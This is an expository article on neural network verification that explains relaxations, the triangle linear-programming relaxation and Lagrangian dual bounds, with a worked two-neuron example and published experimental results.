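# Dual formulations in neural network verification and the incompleteness introduced by relaxation

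## What a neural network verifier has to prove

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. The usual example is an image classifier that must keep labelling a photograph a cat however someone alters its pixels within a stated limit. Researchers have known since 2013 that accurate networks often fail this test, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image (adversarial examples) can flip the label. Testing cannot rule out such failures. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail elsewhere.

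A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a property. Exact proof can take too much computation, so most verifiers solve an easier problem, called a relaxation, that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. They often solve it through its dual, a second problem that penalizes violations of the equations defining the network. This gives a bound on how badly the property could fail. The bound is valid, but it can be too loose to prove a property that is true.

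### The network, the region and the property

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every entry. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, which is on when its input z is positive and off when z is negative. When z is zero, the output is the same whether the neuron is treated as on or off.

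Correctness is hard to formalise for an image classifier because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to formalise. If each pixel value of an image that the network labels correctly can move up or down by at most a small number epsilon, the possible images form a box. The network is robust around that image if the right label outscores every other label throughout the box.

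*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires that the network's score for "clear of conflict" not exceed 1500 when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Here too each input has a range, so the region is a box, and the property is a linear inequality on the output.

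Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write verification as a search for the largest violation of the property. Let h_0 be the input and h_k the output of layer k, with weights W_k and biases v_k. The problem is then:

```
maximise     c · h_L + d
subject to   h_0 lies in the input region
             h_k = ReLU(W_k h_(k-1) + v_k)    for k = 1, ..., L
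```

The vector c and the number d encode the property c · h_L + d ≤ 0. For robustness, the objective c · h_L + d is the score of one wrong label minus the score of the right one. A classifier's last layer is usually linear, with no ReLU, so it folds into c and d. With ten labels there are nine problems, one for each wrong label, which the verifier can solve one at a time. The property holds on the whole region if the maximum is at most zero; otherwise, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample.

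Choosing h_0 determines every later layer, so the search is over inputs. The formulation still lists the layers as separate variables because a relaxation loosens the layer equations and a dual assigns multipliers to them.

### Bounds from below and from above

Running the network on any single input in the region and measuring the violation gives a lower bound on the maximum. An attack is an algorithm that searches for inputs with large violations, typically by following the gradient uphill. If it finds a positive value, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by rerunning the network on that input. A negative value proves nothing about the rest of the region, and Dvijotham and colleagues warn that testing against weak attacks has led to wrong conclusions about robustness. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, now includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid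 counterexamples where standard attacks tend to miss them.

Proving the property requires an upper bound on the true maximum. A relaxation provides one because it maximises over the original possibilities and more, which cannot lower the maximum. If the upper bound is at most zero, the property holds. If it is positive and the attack has found no counterexample, the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose, and these results do not show which.

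A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A method that computes only one upper bound from a relaxation is sound but incomplete, so it must be able to return "unknown".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters in practice. It describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack, computes incomplete bounds, and then stops. On the 3,373 instances of the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound (splitting a problem into cases and bounding each), found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The plain attack therefore found about 85 percent as many counterexamples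 as the winner, while the plain bounds produced little more than a quarter as many proofs. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the winner had one. Still, most of the difference is on the upper-bound side.

### Pre-activation bounds and interval arithmetic

Most relaxations of ReLU networks first need pre-activation bounds l and u for each neuron, which satisfy l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region, where z is the value entering the neuron's ReLU. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use these bounds to sort the neurons. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the region and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout and outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the region, so the verifier can treat it exactly without extra computation. The difficulty comes from unstable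 neurons, those with l < 0 < u, which may be on for some inputs and off for others.

Interval arithmetic is the way to get the bounds with the least computation. If z is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a bias, and each earlier value has a known range, then u is the sum computed with the top of the range wherever the weight is positive and the bottom wherever it is negative. For l, the choices are reversed. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to l and u gives bounds on the neuron's output, a rule that *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) states as ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u). Repeating the two steps layer by layer gives a range for every neuron and finally for the output, with roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

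The ranges are always valid, but they are often far too wide because the calculation lets each neuron take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours' values.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show the effect. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

- a = x1 + x2 and y1 = ReLU(a)
- b = x1 − x2 and y2 = ReLU(b)

The property to prove is that y1 + y2 is at most 2.5. In the general form above, c = (1, 1) and d = −2.5.

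Each neuron is either on or off, so there are four cases. In each case the output is a linear expression whose maximum is easy to find by hand.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | y1 + y2 equals | Largest value | Reached at (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | a + b = 2·x1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| on | off | a = x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | b = x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

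The exact maximum of y1 + y2 is therefore 2. The largest violation is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Interval arithmetic does not prove this property. It bounds a and b each within [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. It then bounds y1 and y2 each within [0, 2], which gives an upper bound of 4 on their sum. The computed violation is 1.5, and a verifier that relied on this bound alone would have to return "unknown".

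The individual ranges are exact, since a and b both reach −2 and 2. But y1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), where y2 is 0, and y2 equals 2 only at (1, −1), where y1 is 0. The network can produce exactly the non-negative pairs (y1, y2) whose sum is at most 2. Interval arithmetic allows the whole square from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and its bound of 4 comes from the corner (2, 2), which no input reaches.

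### Why exact answers are expensive

Checking every on/off case is a complete method. Two unstable neurons give at most four cases, and n give up to 2^n. Each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Many of those on/off patterns never occur, and a good verifier handles most of the others in groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

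This is because the problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve it in time polynomial in the size of the network, every problem in the class NP could also be solved in polynomial time. Researchers generally assume that this is impossible, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) builds a one-layer network from any graph, meaning a set of points with edges joining some of them. Each point i gets an input x_i between 0 and 1, and each edge between i and j adds two neurons to the output, ReLU(x_i − x_j) and ReLU(x_j − x_i), which sum to |x_i − x_j|. With the other inputs fixed, the output is a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining input, so it reaches its maximum when that input is at one of its ends, 0 or 1. Moving each input in turn to its better end puts every point at 0 or 1 without lowering the output,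 which then equals the number of edges between the two groups. The network's maximum is therefore the largest number of edges that any division into two groups can cut. Finding that number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, and a verifier that could always find the exact maximum of a one-layer network would solve it.

Katz and colleagues gave the original proof in 2017, using the satisfiability of logical formulas. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the result already holds with a single hidden layer and a single output.

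Later work shows that the hardness does not depend on having many inputs or precisely chosen weights. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Soltanalian shows that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, adding small random noise to every weight and bias does not make verification fast on all networks. Soltanalian notes that this does not establish whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

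Approximating the answer is not easier in general. Weng and colleagues studied the smallest change to an input that alters a network's answer, measuring a change by the sum of its absolute values over all inputs. A verifier that certifies a smaller radius as safe gives a lower bound on this distance. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for the distance in a network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. Their theorem applies to this measure of change, not to the box around an image. For a single input in an interval, which is a one-dimensional box, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* gives a comparable result about approximating the extreme value of the output.

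A counterexample that refutes a property is short and easy to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies the problem of proving that none exists as coNP-complete, so researchers do not expect every true property to have a short proof.

Unless P = NP, a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must therefore answer "unknown" on some true properties. Better engineering can make those cases rarer, but the evidence on how rare they are for networks of practical interest is mixed. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 of 60,000 properties timed out, including 14 percent of those on the worst network.

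### Convex sets, linear programs and convex hulls

The easier problems that verifiers solve instead are mostly convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. The graph of ReLU is not convex because it bends at 0. It contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 1). The difficulty comes entirely from these bends, one for each unstable neuron.

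A linear program maximizes a linear function over a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities and equations. Such a region is always convex, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and algorithms can find it in polynomial time. Each row of the table above is a small linear program, because fixing the signs of a and b makes the ReLU equations linear, and the sign conditions are themselves linear inequalities. Sälzer and Lange base their repair on the same observation that the remaining problem is a linear program once the right on/off pattern is given, so the hard part is finding the pattern.

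The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the original set, and a linear function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a linear function has the same maximum on the hull as on the original set.

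Verification can therefore be written as a linear program with an exact answer. The program maximises the violation over the convex hull of all combinations of input and neuron values that the network can produce over the region. The difficulty is listing the inequalities that define the hull, since a fast way of doing this for every network would also be a fast way of verifying every network. Practical relaxations use a larger convex set with a shorter description, for instance by taking the hull of one neuron at a time. Interval arithmetic is a crude relaxation of this kind that uses a box. In the two-neuron network, the full hull gives a bound of 2 and the box gives 4, so a relaxation in between can prove the property only if it brings the bound down to 2.5 or lower.

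## Replacing each ReLU by a convex region, and the true properties this loses

The usual compromise between the full convex hull and the box keeps the network's linear equations and replaces the graph of each ReLU with its convex hull. This gives a linear program not much larger than the network. On the two-neuron network, its bound on y1 + y2 is 3, which still does not prove that the sum is at most 2.5.

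### From one ReLU to a triangle

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. Between those bounds the graph of y = ReLU(z) has two straight pieces, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with those three points as corners, and three inequalities describe it:

```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
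```

The first two constraints keep y on or above the ReLU's graph. The third keeps it on or below the chord, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Ehlers (2017) proposed this triangle relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as a linear approximation to help an exact solver. A stable neuron needs no triangle, because its ReLU is already linear over the region.

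At each z, the relaxation can overestimate a neuron's output by up to the vertical distance between the chord and the graph. This distance is zero at z = l and z = u, and largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). The maximum is 1 when l = −2 and u = 2, but only about 0.01 when l = −0.01 and u = 2, so a barely unstable neuron adds very little slack.

The same construction works for other activation functions. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove that the region between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it is the graph's convex hull. For ReLU, these two functions are max(0, z) and the chord.

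The triangle relaxation can also be derived from the exact verification problem by allowing fractional switches. An exact solver can give each unstable neuron a switch s that must be 0 or 1, and impose y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − s) and y ≤ us. Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and s = 0 forces y = 0. This encoding, which Tsay (2026) uses in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers). If s can instead be any number from 0 to 1, y can be largest when its two upper limits are equal. This happens at s = (z − l)/(u − l), where their common value is the chord. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note this correspondence in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

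### The linear program for a whole network

Write z_k for the vector of values entering the ReLUs of layer k. The relaxed problem is:

```
maximise     c · h_L + d
subject to   h_0 lies in the input box
             z_k = W_k h_(k-1) + v_k                    for k = 1, ..., L
and for each neuron, with its own l and u:
             h = z                                      if l ≥ 0
             h = 0                                      if u ≤ 0
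             h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)       if l < 0 < u
```

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) write this program for a network of any depth as minimising a margin.

Writing down the program requires l and u for every neuron. For the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact values because the inputs vary independently. For a later neuron, a verifier can solve the same kind of program on the layers before it, once to maximise the neuron's z and once to minimise it. Tjeng and colleagues save time by starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for neurons that might still be unstable. On one handwritten-digit classifier, this cut the average total time per image from 7.77 seconds to 3.52.

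Solving one of these programs is manageable, but a training run would require solving an enormous number of them. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the program as small and relatively easy to solve in practice. Wong and Kolter would have needed to solve one for every example and every wrong label during training, which they call intractable by standard methods.

### The bound of 3

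In the two-neuron network both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so each chord is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two chords gives

```
y1 + y2  ≤  (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1  =  x1 + 2  ≤  3
```

The linear program reaches this value at the input (1, 0), where a and b both equal 1 and the triangles allow y1 = y2 = 1.5. The real network gives y1 = y2 = 1 there. No other input produces the pair (1.5, 1.5), because y1 + y2 never exceeds 2 in the real network.

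The relaxation gap is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. With a limit of 2.5, the relaxed violation is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The property is true, so no attack can find an actual violation, and a verifier with only this bound must return "unknown". The same happens for every limit from 2 up to, but not including, 3. The triangles still improve on interval arithmetic, which cannot prove any limit below 4.

The solution is not unique. Any input with x1 = 1 gives the optimal value of 3, but the excess can be split differently between the two neurons. At (1, 0), the relaxation overestimates each neuron's output by 0.5. At (1, 1), it gives the first neuron its correct value of 2 but gives the second, whose input is 0, a value of 1 instead of 0.

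### Where the slack comes from

Better bounds on a and b would not help, because −2 and 2 are the true extremes of both. The relaxation fails because it treats the two neurons separately. Salman and colleagues list this first among the possible sources of looseness. They note that the verifier relaxes each layer over a box of pre-activation bounds, and so loses correlations between neurons in that layer. Liu and colleagues make the same observation about the triangle in their survey.

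The loss is visible in the example. Since a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, the pair (a, b) always lies in the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2. The linear program enforces this on a and b themselves, because it keeps their equations. But the verifier draws the triangles as though (a, b) could be anywhere in the square from (−2, −2) to (2, 2). The false point y1 = y2 = 1.5 is a weighted average of what the two ReLUs would output at three corners of that square:

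| (a, b) | (y1, y2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 1/2 |
| (2, −2) | (2, 0) | 1/4 |
| (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | 1/4 |

The average of the (a, b) column is (1, 1). The program accepts this point because it is inside the diamond, although none of the three corners is.

If the weights are changed so that a = 2·x1 and b = 2·x2, the bounds and the triangles stay the same, but every point of the square can now occur. The linear program gives 4, which the network outputs at the input (1, 1). Both networks have two unstable neurons, but only the first has a gap.

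The second source is the recursion. Each layer's bounds depend on earlier bounds, so slack in an early layer widens the triangles in later ones. Suppose the original two-neuron network had one more neuron, computing ReLU(y1 + y2 − 2.5). Its true input never exceeds −0.5, so it always outputs 0. A verifier that bounds this input with the linear program gets the range [−2.5, 0.5], has to treat the neuron as unstable, and can prove only that its output is at most 0.5. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic for the bounds gets [−2.5, 1.5]. This raises the chord, so the bound on the output is 1.125 even if the verifier solves the final linear program exactly.

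This compounds quickly in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter built a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and let its two inputs vary by 0.05. The first output ranged over about [1.81, 1.85], but passing ranges from layer to layer gave bounds of [−11.68, 13.47]. Their convex relaxation followed the true set of outputs closely.

Salman and colleagues point out that the relaxation loses some precision at every unstable neuron, which is why the size of the input region matters so much. When Wong and Kolter raised the allowed variation on random networks of this kind to 0.25, the relaxed region became much larger than the true one, because more neurons were unstable and each triangle was larger. The number of unstable neurons is still only a rough guide, as the network with a = 2·x1 and b = 2·x2 shows. Slack at a neuron affects the final bound only if the program's optimum lies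 where that neuron's triangle is thick.

### Slack from the algorithm

No method of solving the linear program can recover any of these losses, because they belong to its constraints. A verifier may lose more by not solving the program to its optimum. Many verifiers skip the solver and compute an upper bound on the optimum by working backwards through the network once, which takes far less time. The results then come in a fixed order:

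```
exact answer  ≤  linear program with the tightest l and u it can supply
              ≤  linear program with looser l and u
              ≤  fast bound using those looser l and u
```

In the two-neuron network, the fast method adds the two chords, as above, and reaches the program's optimum of 3. In larger networks, its bound is usually looser than the program's optimum.

Knowing the main source of the slack helps researchers decide what to work on. Faster linear programming would fix slack caused by the fast method, but reducing slack caused by the triangles would require a different relaxation or splitting the problem into cases.

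### The 2019 measurement

Salman and colleagues tried to settle this by solving the linear program properly. Their full version finds l and u for every hidden neuron by linear programming, layer by layer, then solves one more program for each wrong label. By their estimate, a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 10,000 programs per image. At ten seconds per program, ten images would take about 11 days on one processor. They ran around 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years.

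They compared the full program with Wong and Kolter's fast bound, projected gradient descent (a strong attack), and the exact mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unaltered or after some permitted change. The attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound by counting every image it cannot prove robust.

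The rows below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. "Adversarial" training (ADV-MLP-B in the paper) uses examples found by an attack. "Fast bound" training (LPD-MLP-B) minimises a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound. "Standard" training (NOR-MLP-B) does neither.

| Training | Epsilon | Attack | Exact solver | Full linear program | Fast bound |
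|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Standard | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Standard | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Fast bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Fast bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

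For the adversarially trained network at epsilon 0.1, the exact solver ran out of time on about 18 percent of the test set, so it gives only a range for the share of robust images. It proved 65.63 percent of the images robust, while the full linear program proved 38.41 percent. At least 27 percent of the test set is therefore provably robust but impossible to certify with the triangle relaxation, and the figure could be as high as 45 percent if all the undecided images are robust. Solving the linear program fully instead of using the fast bound recovered just under 10 percentage points, so most of the slack for this network comes from the relaxation.

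The results for the standard network at epsilon 0.05 are much less informative. The linear program comes within 4 points of the exact solver's upper figure, but only because the solver timed out on so many images. The attack broke 53 percent of the test set, and the results do not show how many of the remaining images are robust. Exact verification has become faster since 2019, so these ranges would probably be narrower today, but the linear-program column would stay the same because it reports the optimum of a fixed problem.

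The results differ for networks trained against the fast bound. At epsilon 0.1, the full program is within 3 points of the exact answer. At 0.3, it is within a third of a point, while the fast bound is almost 7 points worse than the program, so nearly all the slack at 0.3 comes from the algorithm. Salman and colleagues give this little weight because a network with 60 percent robust error is not much use, however precisely it can be verified.

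In a second experiment they asked how large epsilon could be before robustness failed, using ten images each from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, for standard and adversarial training, the attack broke the network at values of epsilon roughly 1.5 to 5 times the largest value the linear programs could certify. An attack can overestimate the smallest epsilon that breaks a network, so part of that difference may not come from the relaxation. But Tjeng and colleagues computed this smallest value exactly for 100 MNIST images on small networks, and the best certified value for box-shaped regions was still less than half of it.

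The shortfall grew with depth, as expected from the recursion. For adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, the median shortfall of the full program relative to the attack was 33 percent with two hidden layers and 64 percent with nine. Salman and colleagues also tested an intermediate method that takes l and u from the fast bound and solves only the final program exactly. On an adversarially trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, the average certified epsilon was 0.0208 with the fast bound, 0.0220 with the intermediate method and 0.0285 with the full program, so most of the improvement came from better bounds on the hidden neurons. Even the full program's result was far below the attack's 0.129.

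Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that the usual Lagrangian duals are subject to it too. Their experiments do not cover methods that relax several neurons together or split the problem into cases.

### Why training changes the gap

In Wong and Kolter's MNIST experiments, training against the bound made the network more robust and the bound much tighter. At epsilon 0.1, an attack raised the error of a conventionally trained network to 81.68 percent, and the bound could not certify any images. After training against the bound, the error under attack was 4.11 percent, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 5.82 percent. Ordinary test error rose from 1.07 to 1.80 percent.

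The second change occurs because the training loss contains the bound. The bound includes a term for the slack at each unstable neuron, so gradient descent can lower the loss by moving neurons away from zero or by giving less weight to those that remain unstable. Adversarial training does not encourage this, because an attack evaluates only real inputs, and so the impossible points inside the triangles never enter the loss.

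Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. At epsilon 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs per image were possibly unstable in the network trained against the fast bound, compared with 546 in the adversarially trained one. Exact verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the first network and 136 seconds for the second.

Training against a different relaxation does not have the same effect. Tjeng and colleagues examined a network with 500 hidden neurons, trained against a semidefinite relaxation, a convex relaxation that can account for interactions between neurons. About 298 of its neurons were possibly unstable. The semidefinite method showed that its robust error was at most 34.77 percent. Salman and colleagues appear to have tested the same network. They label it adversarially trained, but report identical test error and exact-solver figures.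 Their full linear program could only show that its robust error was at most 60.14 percent.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested the role of unstable neurons more directly by adding a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron during training. The penalty is high when l and u have opposite signs and low when they have the same sign. On MNIST, one setting of the penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16 percent of the number without it and made exact verification 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. They measured the time an exact solver took, so this is only indirect evidence about the relaxation gap, though they expected the method to tighten relaxations as well.

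Making neurons stable limits what a network can represent, because a network whose neurons are all stable over a region is linear there. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the penalty raised the share of images that Xiao and colleagues could prove robust from 7.09 to 20.27 percent. However, accuracy fell from 50.69 to 40.45 percent on unaltered images and from 31.28 to 26.78 percent under attack. The drop under attack suggests that the network became less robust, even though it was easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

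Training against the bound may also help only with perturbations of about the size used in training. In the second experiment of Salman and colleagues, networks trained this way had clearly smaller gaps on MNIST, but not consistently on CIFAR-10. For one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the median shortfall of the full program was 43 percent after training against the bound, 25 percent after adversarial training and 44 percent after standard training. A likely reason is that training used changes of up to 8/255, about 0.03, while the attack needed an average of 0.157 to break that network. At five times the size used in training, many neurons that training had made stable could be unstable again.

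More recent work by Tsay adds the gap itself to the training loss. Tsay trains networks that stand in for complicated functions inside larger optimisation problems, and penalises wide pre-activation bounds, unstable neurons and the linear program's gap at the training points. These penalties cut the time to solve the resulting mixed-integer programs by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping accuracy competitive. Only someone who controls the training can use them, so for an existing network the verifier has to find a tighter bound without changing the weights.

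## Moving the constraints into the objective

Dvijotham and colleagues start from the exact problem rather than relaxing each ReLU to a triangle. They remove both the linear and the ReLU equations from the constraints and add a penalty to the objective for violating them. On the two-neuron network, the best bound from this method is 3, no better than the linear program's. The method's advantage is that computing one bound takes about as much work as a forward and backward pass through the network, and every bound found during the optimization is valid, not only the best one.

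### A multiplier for every equation

Write z_k again for the vector of values entering the ReLUs of layer k. Each layer of the exact problem has a linear equation, z_k = W_k h_(k-1) + v_k, and a ReLU equation, h_k = ReLU(z_k). Dvijotham and colleagues give every entry of these equations a multiplier, μ for the linear ones and λ for the ReLU ones, and maximise

```
c · ReLU(z_L) + d
    + sum over k = 1, ..., L    of  μ_k · (z_k − W_k h_(k-1) − v_k)
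    + sum over k = 1, ..., L−1  of  λ_k · (h_k − ReLU(z_k))
```

The last ReLU equation needs no multiplier because the objective already contains ReLU(z_L) in place of h_L.

This expression is the Lagrangian of the verification problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* defines a Lagrangian as a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint functions, and does not require the problem to be convex. Each bracket is the error in one equation at the chosen values, and its multiplier is the weight on that error. The error can be positive or negative, so the multiplier can be too.

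Only simple constraints remain. The input h_0 must lie in the input region, each entry of z_k between its pre-activation bounds l and u, and each entry of h_k between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). Within these limits, a neuron's output can vary independently of its input, but the objective includes a multiplier term for any difference between the output and the ReLU of the input. The maximum, as a function of the multipliers, is the dual function D(μ, λ).

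### Why any multipliers will do

For any input in the region, the values h_k and z_k that the network computes satisfy the remaining constraints and make every bracket zero. At these values the Lagrangian equals the true violation c · h_L + d, so its maximum D(μ, λ) is at least that large.

This argument proves weak duality: it applies to every input, so D(μ, λ) is an upper bound on the largest violation. It doesn't depend on the values of the multipliers or the shape of the activation function. It does require valid pre-activation bounds, because otherwise the remaining constraints might exclude values the network can produce.

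Poor multipliers therefore loosen the bound but keep it valid. A verifier can guess some multipliers, improve them while time allows, and stop. An algorithm that approaches the optimum of the triangle relaxation from below through feasible points cannot safely stop early, because its current value may still be below the true maximum.

Dvijotham and colleagues also use this freedom to tighten the pre-activation bounds. They set up a dual problem of the same kind for each hidden neuron. There may be thousands of these problems, but the verifier can stop optimizing each one after a few steps.

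### One small problem for each neuron

The Lagrangian looks like a maximisation over all the neurons at once. Collecting the terms that contain each variable shows that it is much easier than that. With Wᵀ for the matrix W with its rows and columns exchanged, and with λ_L = −c, the terms are:

```
input                      −(W_1ᵀ μ_1) · h_0
hidden outputs (k < L)     (λ_k − W_(k+1)ᵀ μ_(k+1)) · h_k
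values entering the ReLUs  μ_k · z_k − λ_k · ReLU(z_k)
constants                  d − sum of μ_k · v_k
```

No term multiplies one variable by another, and each variable has its own limits, so the maximum of the sum is the sum of separate maxima. At the maximum, an entry of h_k is at its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and at its lower bound if its coefficient is negative.

For a value z entering a ReLU, the verifier has to maximise μz − λ·ReLU(z) between l and u. This function is linear on each side of zero, so its maximum is at l, at u or at zero:

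```
max(μ·l, 0, (μ − λ)·u)            if l < 0 < u
max(μ·l, μ·u)                     if u ≤ 0
max((μ − λ)·l, (μ − λ)·u)         if l ≥ 0
```

A network with 10,000 neurons thus needs 10,000 comparisons of two or three numbers. Most of the computation is multiplication by the matrices Wᵀ, as in backpropagation. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) exploit this in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* by running dual methods in ordinary deep-learning software, where one graphics processor can work on several hundred bounding problems at a time.

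Other activation functions change only the one-neuron formula. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is smooth, so the maximum is either at an end of the range or where the slope of μz − λσ(z) is zero. Dvijotham and colleagues solve for the zero-slope points and get σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2, which has solutions only when μ/λ is between 0 and 1/4, so the verifier compares at most four numbers. Tanh has a similar formula. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of values, takes more work because the group does not split into single neurons. The verifier treats each member as the largest in turn, and each case requires a search over one number. If the maximum has no formula for some activation function, the verifier can cut [l, u] into pieces and bound μz and the activation term separately on each piece, and shorter pieces give a tighter bound.

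The input term can also accommodate different kinds of input region, since it requires only the maximum of a linear function over the region. Suppose an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The set of permitted images is not convex, but the verifier can still compute the maximum exactly, because the largest increase in a linear function over this set is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute values of its coefficients.

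### The dual curve of the two-neuron network

The example has a single layer, so there are two multipliers, m1 for the equation a = x1 + x2 and m2 for b = x1 − x2. Leaving out the constant −2.5, the Lagrangian is

```
ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + m1·(a − x1 − x2) + m2·(b − x1 + x2)
```

where a and b can be anything in [−2, 2], and x1 and x2 anything in [−1, 1]. Set both multipliers to the same number m. Then x2 cancels, and x1 has the coefficient −2m, so the input contributes at most 2|m|. Each neuron contributes the larger of 2 + 2m, at the value 2, and −2m, at the value −2. (The third candidate, 0, never wins, because the other two add up to 2.) The bound on y1 + y2 is therefore

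```
D(m) = 2·max(2 + 2m, −2m) + 2|m|
```

| m | Maximising a and b | From the neurons | From the input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| −1/2 | −2 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1/4 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

At m = 0, violating the equations carries no penalty, so a and b both go to 2 and the bound is 4, the same as interval arithmetic gives. De Palma and colleagues note that in larger networks, too, interval bounds correspond to setting every multiplier to zero.

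A negative m penalises values of a and b that are too large and rewards values that are too small. At m = −1/2, the maximum over the inputs is at x1 = 1, and x2 can be taken as 0, so the correct value of both a and b is 1. Setting both to 2 gives outputs that total 4 and a penalty of 1/2 for each neuron, so the objective is 3. Setting both to −2 also gives 3, because the outputs are zero but each value is 3 too low, which adds 1.5 per neuron. Lowering m further increases both the penalty and the reward. At m = −1, the rewards for setting both values to −2 total 6.

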